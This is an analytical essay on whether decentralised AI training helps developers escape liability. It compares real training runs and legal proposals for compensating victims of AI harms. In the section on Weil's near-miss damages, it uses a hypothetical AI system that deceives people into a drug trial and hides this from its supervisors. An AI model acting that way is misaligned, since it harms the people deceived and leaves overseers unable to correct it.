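Networks of independent owners have produced much smaller models. MMLU, the test in the table, consists of exam questions with four possible answers, so guessing scores about 25%. The compute figures for Consilience and Covenant-72B are approximations based on six operations per weight per token.

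| Run | Size and compute | Who supplied the computers | Who organised and paid for it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion weights; 6 × 10²² FLOP | 30 approved contributors, up to 14 machines at once | Prime Intellect, a startup with venture funding; contributors donated computing power | 33% on MMLU |
| INTELLECT-2 (2025) | 32 billion weights; further training of an existing model | More than 800 machines, open to anyone | Prime Intellect | Apparently no better than the model it started from |
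| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion weights; about 3 × 10²³ FLOP | Approved contributors | Nous Research, a startup with venture funding | 24% on MMLU |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion weights; about 5 × 10²³ FLOP | At least 70 contributors, about 17 at a time; open to anyone | Covenant AI; contributors earned cryptocurrency | 67% on MMLU |

*INTELLECT-2* (2025) started with QwQ-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and trained it further using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training favours the attempts that score well. This suits scattered computers because most of the work is generating attempts, which machines can do separately with a slightly outdated copy of the model. Kryś and colleagues note that INTELLECT-2 seemed to score below QwQ-32B in later tests, though they are unsure whether decentralised training was why.

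Covenant-72B is the strongest result so far. Lidin and colleagues compare it with the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2, which Meta trained centrally on nearly twice as much text and published in 2023. Covenant-72B scored higher on two of seven tests, one of them MMLU, and lower on the other five, by up to 5.4 percentage points. This is a good result for a model trained over ordinary internet connections, but the comparison may overstate how well the method works, because by 2026 developers had better training data and recipes than Meta had three years earlier. According to *ImportAI 449*, people would have been pleased to use the model in 2023 or 2024 but might find it a bit old-fashioned in 2026.

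Covenant AI also directed the run more than its open membership suggests. Contributors needed at least eight B200s, which are expensive Nvidia data-centre chips, so almost everyone with a home computer was excluded. A program called a validator scored their work and chose up to 20 contributions per round. Contributors exchanged their changes through storage run by Cloudflare, a large American company. When progress slowed late in the run, the team lowered the rate at which the model learned from each round. A court trying to establish who controlled the training could start with Covenant AI.

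The network that paid the contributors may have had a central figure too. Covenant-72B ran on Bittensor, a blockchain that issues a token called TAO to people who contribute to AI projects. Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, alleged that Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves kept effective control of the network while claiming to have given it up. Three people formally shared authority over upgrades, but Dare said that Steeves made changes alone whenever he chose. Dare also accused him of suspending the tokens going to Covenant AI's projects. According to the cryptocurrency news site Unchained, those tokens were the team's income.

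Steeves replied that he had no power to suspend them, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*. The dispute matters for liability because control of the rewards is a form of control over the network. Covenant AI organised the run under its own name, so it is identifiable whoever is right, but a plaintiff might have a second identifiable defendant if Dare is right.

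### How far behind the frontier

Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, roughly 1,000 times the compute of Covenant-72B. The gap with a frontier model of late 2026 is probably larger, because Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest runs in December 2026 would use around ten times the compute of Grok 4 and 10,000 times that of Covenant-72B.

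The compute used in decentralised training has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, faster than in frontier training. Epoch AI calculated in December 2025 that, if both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years, around the middle of 2031. It therefore does not expect them to reach the frontier this decade. Growth is also easier from a very small base. To stay on the trend, a decentralised network would have to complete a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2027, a year after the Covenant-72B report.

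Epoch AI thinks the techniques could work at a much larger scale and that the main difficulty is assembling enough chips. It uses two earlier networks to estimate what might be possible:

- **Folding@home:** Volunteers lent their computers to this project to simulate proteins for medical research. At its peak it had enough raw computing power for a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, similar to GPT-4.
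- **Bitcoin:** The machines that maintain the Bitcoin network are worth about $30 billion. The same money spent on AI chips would pay for a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

These comparisons suggest that decentralised AI networks could grow by between 30 and 3,000 times, a range too wide to be much help in predicting their eventual size. Even the lower figure may be optimistic. Kryś and colleagues caution that Folding@home's work was very different from AI training, so its raw computing power isn't directly comparable. Bitcoin attracted far more hardware because its participants expected to make money, and an AI network would have to offer comparable rewards to attract as much.

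### Why the organisers chose this form

Limited electricity supply explains why large companies link their data centres, but not why startups recruit independent computer owners. A run with 17 contributors, each using eight chips, uses about as many chips as a small data centre, and Covenant AI would not have needed a new power plant to put them in one place.

Google gives the use of idle hardware as one reason for training on scattered computers. Douillard says that Decoupled DiLoCo can use spare chips wherever they are and combine older chips with newer ones. Operators of independent networks hope to do the same with other people's chips. Epoch AI counts the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s worldwide, with less than 2% in the largest data centre, and thinks a significant fraction of the total could be idle for long periods. But training Covenant-72B required modern chips that their owners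 could usually have rented out, so the rewards probably attracted participants more than the chance to use idle equipment did.

Token rewards let Covenant AI pay contributors without raising all the money first. They also kept the run going when people left. On average, 24 contributors were submitting work at any time for at most 20 places, so a replacement was usually ready. Tokens also carry legal risks, since courts may treat holders who vote on a network's affairs as partners who are liable for its debts. An organiser whose main aim was to escape liability would therefore have had a reason to avoid tokens.

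Organisers most often give ideological reasons for training models on scattered computers. In *INTELLECT–1*, which announced the run, Prime Intellect says it wants to ensure that artificial general intelligence will be "open-source, transparent, and accessible". Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, want people to be able to train models without depending on a giant cloud company. Their method gives each worker only one part of the model so smaller chips can take part, but they have tested training only on very small models. There is also commercial interest. Kryś and colleagues estimated in mid-2025 that startups in this field had raised about $145 million from investors.

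Acting on these beliefs doesn't require scattered computers. In September 2026 the organisation behind the Marin project started training a model with 535 billion weights, 23 billion of them active at a time, on 18 trillion tokens. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) says the charitable foundation of Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and his wife donated the computing power. Anyone can follow the run live, and the project publishes its code and experiments. By the usual approximation, the run needs about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is five times as much as Covenant-72B needed and more than any network of independent contributors had assembled.

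There is little sign that liability was a motive. Google DeepMind published DiLoCo in November 2023, before the chatbot injury suits and before Senator Wiener introduced SB 1047. Prime Intellect did not mention lawsuits in its announcement. Its behaviour is better evidence, because it put its name on INTELLECT-1, approved the contributors, named many of them and let the public watch the training on a dashboard. This is almost the opposite of what von Lohmann advised file-sharing companies to do.

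Prime Intellect then trained its next major model, INTELLECT-3, in a central cluster, according to Epoch AI. The run included reinforcement learning, the kind of training that suits scattered computers best. If the company adopted decentralised training to protect itself from lawsuits, it gave up that protection just as its models were becoming more capable.

### What scattered training would have to save

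*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) estimates that training a model with about 10²⁵ FLOP on scattered computers joined by slow links costs roughly three times as much as training it centrally. A developer would pay the extra cost to avoid liability only if it expected to save more than that in damages.

Suppose a training run would cost $10 million in one data centre and $30 million on scattered computers. Scattering it would save the developer money only if it cut expected liability (the chance of being held liable times the award) by more than $20 million, and by more still if it also reduced revenue. If the likely award is $200 million, the chance of liability would have to fall by more than ten percentage points, for example from 30% to below 20%. A developer whose chance was already under 10% could not recover the extra cost even if scattered training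 removed its liability entirely.

The penalty would be lower with fewer workers. Epoch AI's estimate for eight workers implies a cost of about $15 million, so expected liability would have to fall by only $5 million to offset the penalty. But with eight contributors, a victim would have at most eight owners to pursue, plus the organiser.

Lost revenue could easily matter more than the training cost. Under DiLoCo, every worker holds a full copy of the model, so contributors could run it themselves or pass it on, and the organiser would find it hard to charge for access. In the invented example of a developer choosing how to release its model, the developer earned $45 million more by hosting the model than by publishing it. If it lost that income on top of the extra training cost, its expected liability would have to fall by more than $65 million for scattered training to be worthwhile.

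It is also unclear why scattering the training would reduce liability. Most claims against AI developers concern how they released a model or what it did to a user, and a company that organises a scattered run and releases the result is in the same position as any other developer. If the developer wants to give up control of the finished model, it can train it in one data centre for $10 million and publish the weights, which would make harm just as hard to trace and save $20 million. Scattered training offers more protection only if no identifiable organiser remains, and every run in the table had one.

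Someone who wants a capable model that no company controls can download one instead of paying to train it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models about four months behind the best closed ones, while Covenant-72B was roughly comparable to a model from 2023. Kryś and colleagues point out that decentralised training could become more important if large developers stopped publishing their weights. Even then, building on an already published model, as Prime Intellect did for INTELLECT-2, would remain much cheaper than training a new one from scratch.

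## Proposals for liability that does not reward giving up control, 2003 to 2026

Judge Posner suggested in the Aimster case of 2003 that a company should have to explain why it could not have prevented misuse, so giving up control would no longer be a defence. Legal scholars and policy researchers have since proposed several other rules. Three invented cases, all involving the same AI model, help to compare them:

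- A rich American company publishes the model's weights. A criminal with no money removes the safeguards, runs the model at home and attacks a hospital's computers, which injures a patient.
- A small firm fine-tunes the published model and sells it to clinics as an assistant. The assistant recommends a dangerous dose, and a patient falls ill.
- An operator whom nobody can identify runs a modified copy abroad and sells access to it. A customer uses it to make a fake nude image of a classmate.

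### Picker's duty to keep improving a product

The law professor Randal Picker had complained since 2002 that the Sony ruling gave companies no reason to redesign their products. Suppose a product has lawful uses worth $10 million and unlawful ones that do $100 of harm, and a $5 change would prevent the harm. The change is clearly worth making, but the ruling protects the maker either way.

Picker (2005), in *Rewinding Sony*, argued that networked products had made the ruling out of date. Unlike Sony with its Betamax, Google could repair a security flaw in its desktop search program without customers having to do anything. If a company could not update its software, that was usually because it had chosen not to be able to. Picker therefore proposed different rules for companies that keep control and companies that give it up:

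- A company that keeps control has the protection Sony had, but must go on updating its product to reduce infringement where this is worth the cost.
- A company that gives up control is liable if people use its product mainly to infringe. Picker would probably also require it to take sensible precautions in the original design.

Under these rules, a file-sharing company that followed von Lohmann's advice to avoid automatic updates would have become easier to sue. Picker also did not want to punish companies for keeping control. He criticised the judge who demanded "zero tolerance" from Napster's filters, because solving the last tenth of a problem can take nine-tenths of the effort.

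The rules fit AI less well. People use general-purpose models mostly for lawful work, so the company that published the weights would pass even the stricter test. The injured hospital patient could rely only on the duty to take precautions before release. The firm selling the medical assistant can update it, so the firm would have to correct dosing errors it learned about. But hackers who took over the update system could corrupt every copy at once.

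### Lichtman and Posner on internet providers

That warning about updates comes from Lichtman and Eric Posner's *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable* (2004), which is about who should pay for the damage done by computer viruses. The people who write viruses are hard to find and can rarely pay.

Lichtman and Posner illustrate the problem with the example of a delivery van that hits a pedestrian. If the driver is easy to find and can afford the damages, the law need not make the employer liable, because the driver and employer can agree in their contract who bears the risk. But if witnesses saw only the company's name on the van, or the driver has no money, the company has too little reason to prevent accidents unless the law makes it pay.

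They give two reasons for making someone other than the wrongdoer pay. That party may be able to detect or prevent the harm, or liability may reduce a harmful activity by raising its price. They argue for holding internet providers liable mainly because providers could prevent harm. A provider could notice unusual traffic, much as a bank notices unusual card payments, and slow or cut off an infected computer.

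Lichtman and Posner also want courts to be sceptical of defendants who arranged not to have control. They object to taxi companies that register each cab as a separate corporation. By the same reasoning, a developer could not defend itself by saying that it had published its weights and could no longer stop anyone from misusing them. The argument about prices works less well for free models, since the developer has no price to raise and can respond to liability only by publishing less.

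Cloud companies that rent out chips are the nearest AI equivalent of internet providers. The victim of the fake nude could sue such a company if it had ignored clear signs of what the anonymous operator was doing. The hospital patient would have no cloud company to sue, because the criminal ran the model at home.

Critics feared that internet providers would cut off every customer who looked risky, because a provider earns little from any one customer but could owe a great deal for that customer's actions. Lichtman and Posner reply that restaurants also benefit their neighbours but still have to follow the health code. If liability makes internet access too expensive, the government can subsidise it. They accept that some monitoring isn't justified. A phone company could reduce crank calls by studying its customers' calling patterns, but the harm is too small to justify the loss of privacy.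 A cloud company that read its customers' prompts would learn far more about them than a phone company would from calling patterns.

### Weil's damages for near misses

A badly designed AI liability rule could encourage developers to publish their model weights. In a statement on Senator Chuck Schumer's website, Mackenzie Arnold discussed penalties for developers who let thieves steal their weights. If the law did not also restrict publication, a developer could avoid the penalties by making the weights public, since there would be nothing left to steal. Arnold suggested applying strict liability only to the largest developers, or combining it with a safe harbour.

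In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) proposed a much broader rule of strict liability. He expects negligence cases to be too narrow. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, points out that when an SUV hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been safer. If AI cases go the same way, courts will check that a developer followed established safety practices but not whether it should have released the model at all. Ramakrishnan is more optimistic that a jury could consider the decision to publish. Under strict liability, courts would not need to decide whether the developer should have released the model.

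Weil's other proposal deals with disasters too large for any developer to pay for. He would make developers pay for them in advance, through punitive damages in smaller cases that could have gone much worse. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors:

1. The drug harms 100 people, who each lose $100,000, so ordinary damages come to $10 million.
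2. The jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is 0.002 × $1 trillion, or $2 billion.
3. The court divides the $2 billion among the victims, so each receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

American law currently makes punitive damages on this scale hard to obtain. They normally require malice or recklessness, and courts dislike awards many times the ordinary damages. Here they would be 200 times as large. Juries would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that never happened, though Weil replies that regulators make similar estimates with less information. The calculation also holds only if every such deployment ends in a lawsuit. If only one in four did, the developer would expect to pay $500 million for imposing an expected loss of $2 billion.

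This matters for open models because publishing the weights makes a lawsuit less likely. In the invented example of a developer choosing how to release its model, publishing earned $5 million before any damages. With a possible award of $2.01 billion, publishing would be profitable only if the chance of being held liable was below about 0.25%. Most developers would do better to withhold the model, but a developer almost certain that nobody could trace the harm to its model would still publish. Weil's proposal removes lack of control as a defence but does not help victims prove which model was involved.

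A Rhode Island bill that Weil helped to design, SB 358, is narrower. It would cover a case in which a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable business and the agent steals people's identities. The victim would have to prove that the agent's conduct would have been a civil wrong if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any firm that modified the model intended it or could have foreseen it. The developer would then pay, whether it hosted the model itself or published it for others to run. The bill would not help the hospital patient, because the criminal intended the attack.

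When several companies contribute to a harm, Weil would let the victim sue all of them. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he explains that some states let a victim collect the whole award from any one defendant, who can then recover the others' shares. In those states, the patient who received the wrong dose could collect from the rich publisher even if the small firm had no money, provided the publisher was also liable.

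Weil thinks a court could plausibly hold Meta liable if terrorists built a biological weapon with a modified Llama model. He is less confident about foreign developers. He suggests a treaty under which countries, particularly the United States and China, would enforce each other's judgments, but doubts that it is feasible. Such a treaty would not help against an anonymous host, because a victim would need to identify the host to get a judgment that could be enforced.

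### Choi and the volunteers

Many open-source programmers are volunteers, and some people think the law should leave them alone. *Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025) compares donated software with donated food and blood. Judges traditionally treated a donor of spoiled food like anyone else who supplied it, and legislatures later created limited safe harbours. The federal law on food donations, for example, protects donors who act in good faith but not those who are grossly negligent.

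In 2026 Choi applied this reasoning to AI models, arguing that the public benefits of a free model do not cancel the usual reasons for requiring due care. Under his rule, developers would gain no advantage from calling a release open or charitable. The hospital patient could sue the publisher for carelessness but would still have to prove which model the criminal used.

The main objection is that volunteers and small developers would stop publishing. Stanford HAI's *Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023) warns that liability for what users do would probably hurt open developers disproportionately. Volunteers earn nothing from a release, so even a small chance of a lawsuit may deter them, and even a successful defence can be expensive. But a duty of due care is less demanding when the danger is small. A student who uploads a model for identifying birds would have little to fear, while a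 company whose model could help someone attack a hospital should expect to test the model before publishing it. If the threat of lawsuits still discouraged harmless projects, a legislature could copy the food donation law and hold unpaid developers liable only for gross negligence. Companies that publish models to promote their other products would not need that protection.

### Ball's certificates and the R Street proposal

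Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would reduce liability in exchange for oversight. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, compares AI with the telephone and electricity. Fraud victims can't sue the phone company that carried the call, and he thinks a technology as general as AI needs similar protection. His system would work like this:

1. A government commission licenses private organisations to set safety and security standards.
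2. A developer that wants to take part chooses one of them, which certifies the developer and audits it every year.
3. Nobody can then sue the developer in tort for harm that users cause by misusing its models, unless it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
4. If the commission finds that an organisation neglected its job, it can revoke the licence. Every developer that organisation certified then loses protection, which gives developers a reason to avoid lax certifiers.

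A certified developer that hosts its model would have little liability for misuse, so it would have little to gain by publishing the weights. Ball's proposal reduces the incentive to give up control more directly than stricter liability does, but it does so by limiting what victims can recover. If the publisher had been careless but not grossly negligent, it would owe the hospital patient nothing. The patient who received the wrong dose could still sue the firm that sold the assistant, because no user had misused it.

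The patient never agreed to give up the claim. A reader raised a similar objection to Ball's Hyperdimensional essay *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, which proposes letting AI companies and their customers divide risks by contract. Such a contract does not settle what a careless developer owes to someone who never signed it. Ball's paper includes a milder version of his certificate, under which courts would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, but a victim could try to prove otherwise.

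Ball also argues that any liability rule would in practice be strict for open models, since the developer of a closed model could always take more precautions. This overstates what negligence law requires, since a defendant need not take every precaution another company could. His own system also has difficulty with open models, because it might include monitoring for illicit requests, which open developers often can't do. He therefore suggests that open models could have separate standards. If those were much easier to meet, publishing a model would again be the easier way to gain protection.

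In the same month, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed that protection from liability should depend on risk. According to its *R Street report calls for federal guidelines, liability shield*, lower-risk open models, such as those used in education, would have broader protection. This would encourage developers to publish models that could do little harm, which is not much of a problem. But a developer cannot guarantee that a published model will stay low-risk. Someone could fine-tune a tutoring model to write phishing emails, so regulators would have to consider what people could turn a model into as well as its intended use.

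In April 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would limit liability for catastrophic harm from AI, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*.

### Compulsory insurance

Weil would require developers to buy insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. A developer could not release a model unless an insurer agreed to provide the cover or investors agreed to set aside enough money.

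Weil told the AXRP podcast that the largest existing insurance policies cover around $10 billion. American regulators value a life at about $10 million when they assess new rules, so such a policy would cover roughly 1,000 deaths. The punitive damages he proposes are meant to deal with larger risks.

Insurance does not solve the problem of proof, because an insurer pays only when its customer is liable. If the hospital patient can't show which model the criminal used, no developer's insurer will pay. Published weights are also harder to insure than hosted models. A provider can shut down a hosted model when its cover ends, but copies of published weights stay in use, so the developer would need to buy many years of cover before release. Makers of light aircraft had similar long-lasting liability for planes they had already sold.

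Insurers may not want to cover AI. Lichtman and Posner noted that insurers already refused substantial cover for computer viruses, because one virus can hit many customers at once. A flaw in a widely copied model could do the same. According to the Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, the richest AI companies could cover their own losses while new competitors could not. Compulsory insurance might therefore concentrate AI development in a few large companies that are easy to sue, whereas the claim about liability predicts a shift toward decentralised, unaccountable forms.

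### Duties on hosts and sellers

Stanford HAI suggests that some rules would work better if they applied downstream of the developer. Gomes lists businesses there that the law could hold responsible, including firms that sell modified models, platforms that host unverified models and chip providers that fail to check their customers.

The firm selling the medical assistant is the easiest case for liability. It chose to use the model in medicine, knows its customers and earns money from them, so it is reasonable to make it pay for defects even if it did not train the model. It may be too small to pay, but compulsory insurance could solve that problem.

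The law could require websites that offer models for download to remove dangerous versions after a valid notice, just as hosts must remove infringing material to keep their copyright safe harbour. If these websites also had to record uploaders' identities, a victim would be more likely to find the person who removed a model's safeguards. Similar duties on cloud and payment companies would let a victim sue a company that kept serving an anonymous foreign service after a warning, though they would not reveal who ran the service.

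Websites might respond by deleting any model that attracted a complaint. They earn nothing directly from most free models, so they would have little reason to defend one. Gomes also points out that liability does little about misuse by people who aren't in business, such as a criminal running a model at home.

### Who pays the victim

The table assumes that courts apply each proposal as its supporters intend. "If traced" means that the victim can prove which model was involved.

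| Proposal | Hospital attack with published weights | Medical assistant sold by a small firm | Fake nude from an anonymous foreign host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picker | The publisher, if traced and it skipped a sensible precaution | The firm, if it failed to make a worthwhile update | Nobody within reach |
| Lichtman and Posner | Perhaps the criminal's internet provider, if it ignored clear signs | The firm | A cloud company within reach, if it ignored clear signs |
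| Weil | The publisher, if traced | The firm, the publisher or both | Perhaps the publisher, if traced |
| Choi | The publisher, if traced and careless | The firm, and the publisher if it was careless too | The publisher, if traced and careless |
| Ball | Nobody, if the publisher is certified and was not grossly negligent | The firm | Nobody within reach, if the publisher is certified |
| R Street Institute | The publisher, if traced and the model was too risky for protection | The firm, unless its product qualifies for protection | Perhaps the publisher, on the same conditions |
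| Compulsory insurance | The publisher's insurer, if the publisher is liable | The firm's insurer | Nobody, because the host would have no policy |
| Duties on hosts and sellers | The download site, if it ignored a notice about the version used | The firm | A cloud, payment or app store company that ignored a warning |

The patient who received the wrong dose has someone to sue under every proposal, because a business sold the product under its own name. The hospital patient is much worse off, because most of the proposals require proof of which model the criminal used. The victim of the fake nude depends mainly on claims against companies that did business with the host, and even then American law may not compensate purely emotional harm.

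### Harms that lawsuits cannot reach

A public fund could pay victims without requiring them to identify the model that harmed them. The United States already has such a fund for vaccine injuries, financed by a tax on vaccines. Ball reports that about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the vaccine programme.

A tax on AI revenue would fall mainly on companies that host their models, since those that give them away earn less. It would therefore reward developers for giving models away. A levy based on training compute would cost a developer the same whether it hosted a model or gave it away. Neither would give developers much reason to be careful unless it also rose with the model's risk.

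Compensation is not enough for a catastrophe that kills thousands of people, and near-miss damages work only if smaller accidents happen first. Weil also describes a kind of harm that is too remote from the publisher's decision for any court to hold the publisher liable. In his example, Meta publishes a model, Chinese laboratories learn from it and get closer to the frontier, OpenAI feels pressure to move faster, and OpenAI's next model injures someone. He concludes that direct regulation of open releases may be justified.

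According to AI Frontiers, members of Congress have repeatedly proposed licensing only low-risk frontier models for open release, which would make it a crime to upload or even download other models. Such a law would do little about models that foreign developers had already published.

Gomes would instead build checks into AI chips so that each chip could verify what it was running. The checks could apply to the criminal at home and the anonymous host without anyone having to identify them first. Ball objects that a monitoring system in every AI chip would be a security weakness, might enable government surveillance, and could drive users to an underground market. The millions of AI chips already in use were built without such checks, so people who wanted to avoid monitoring could keep using them for years.
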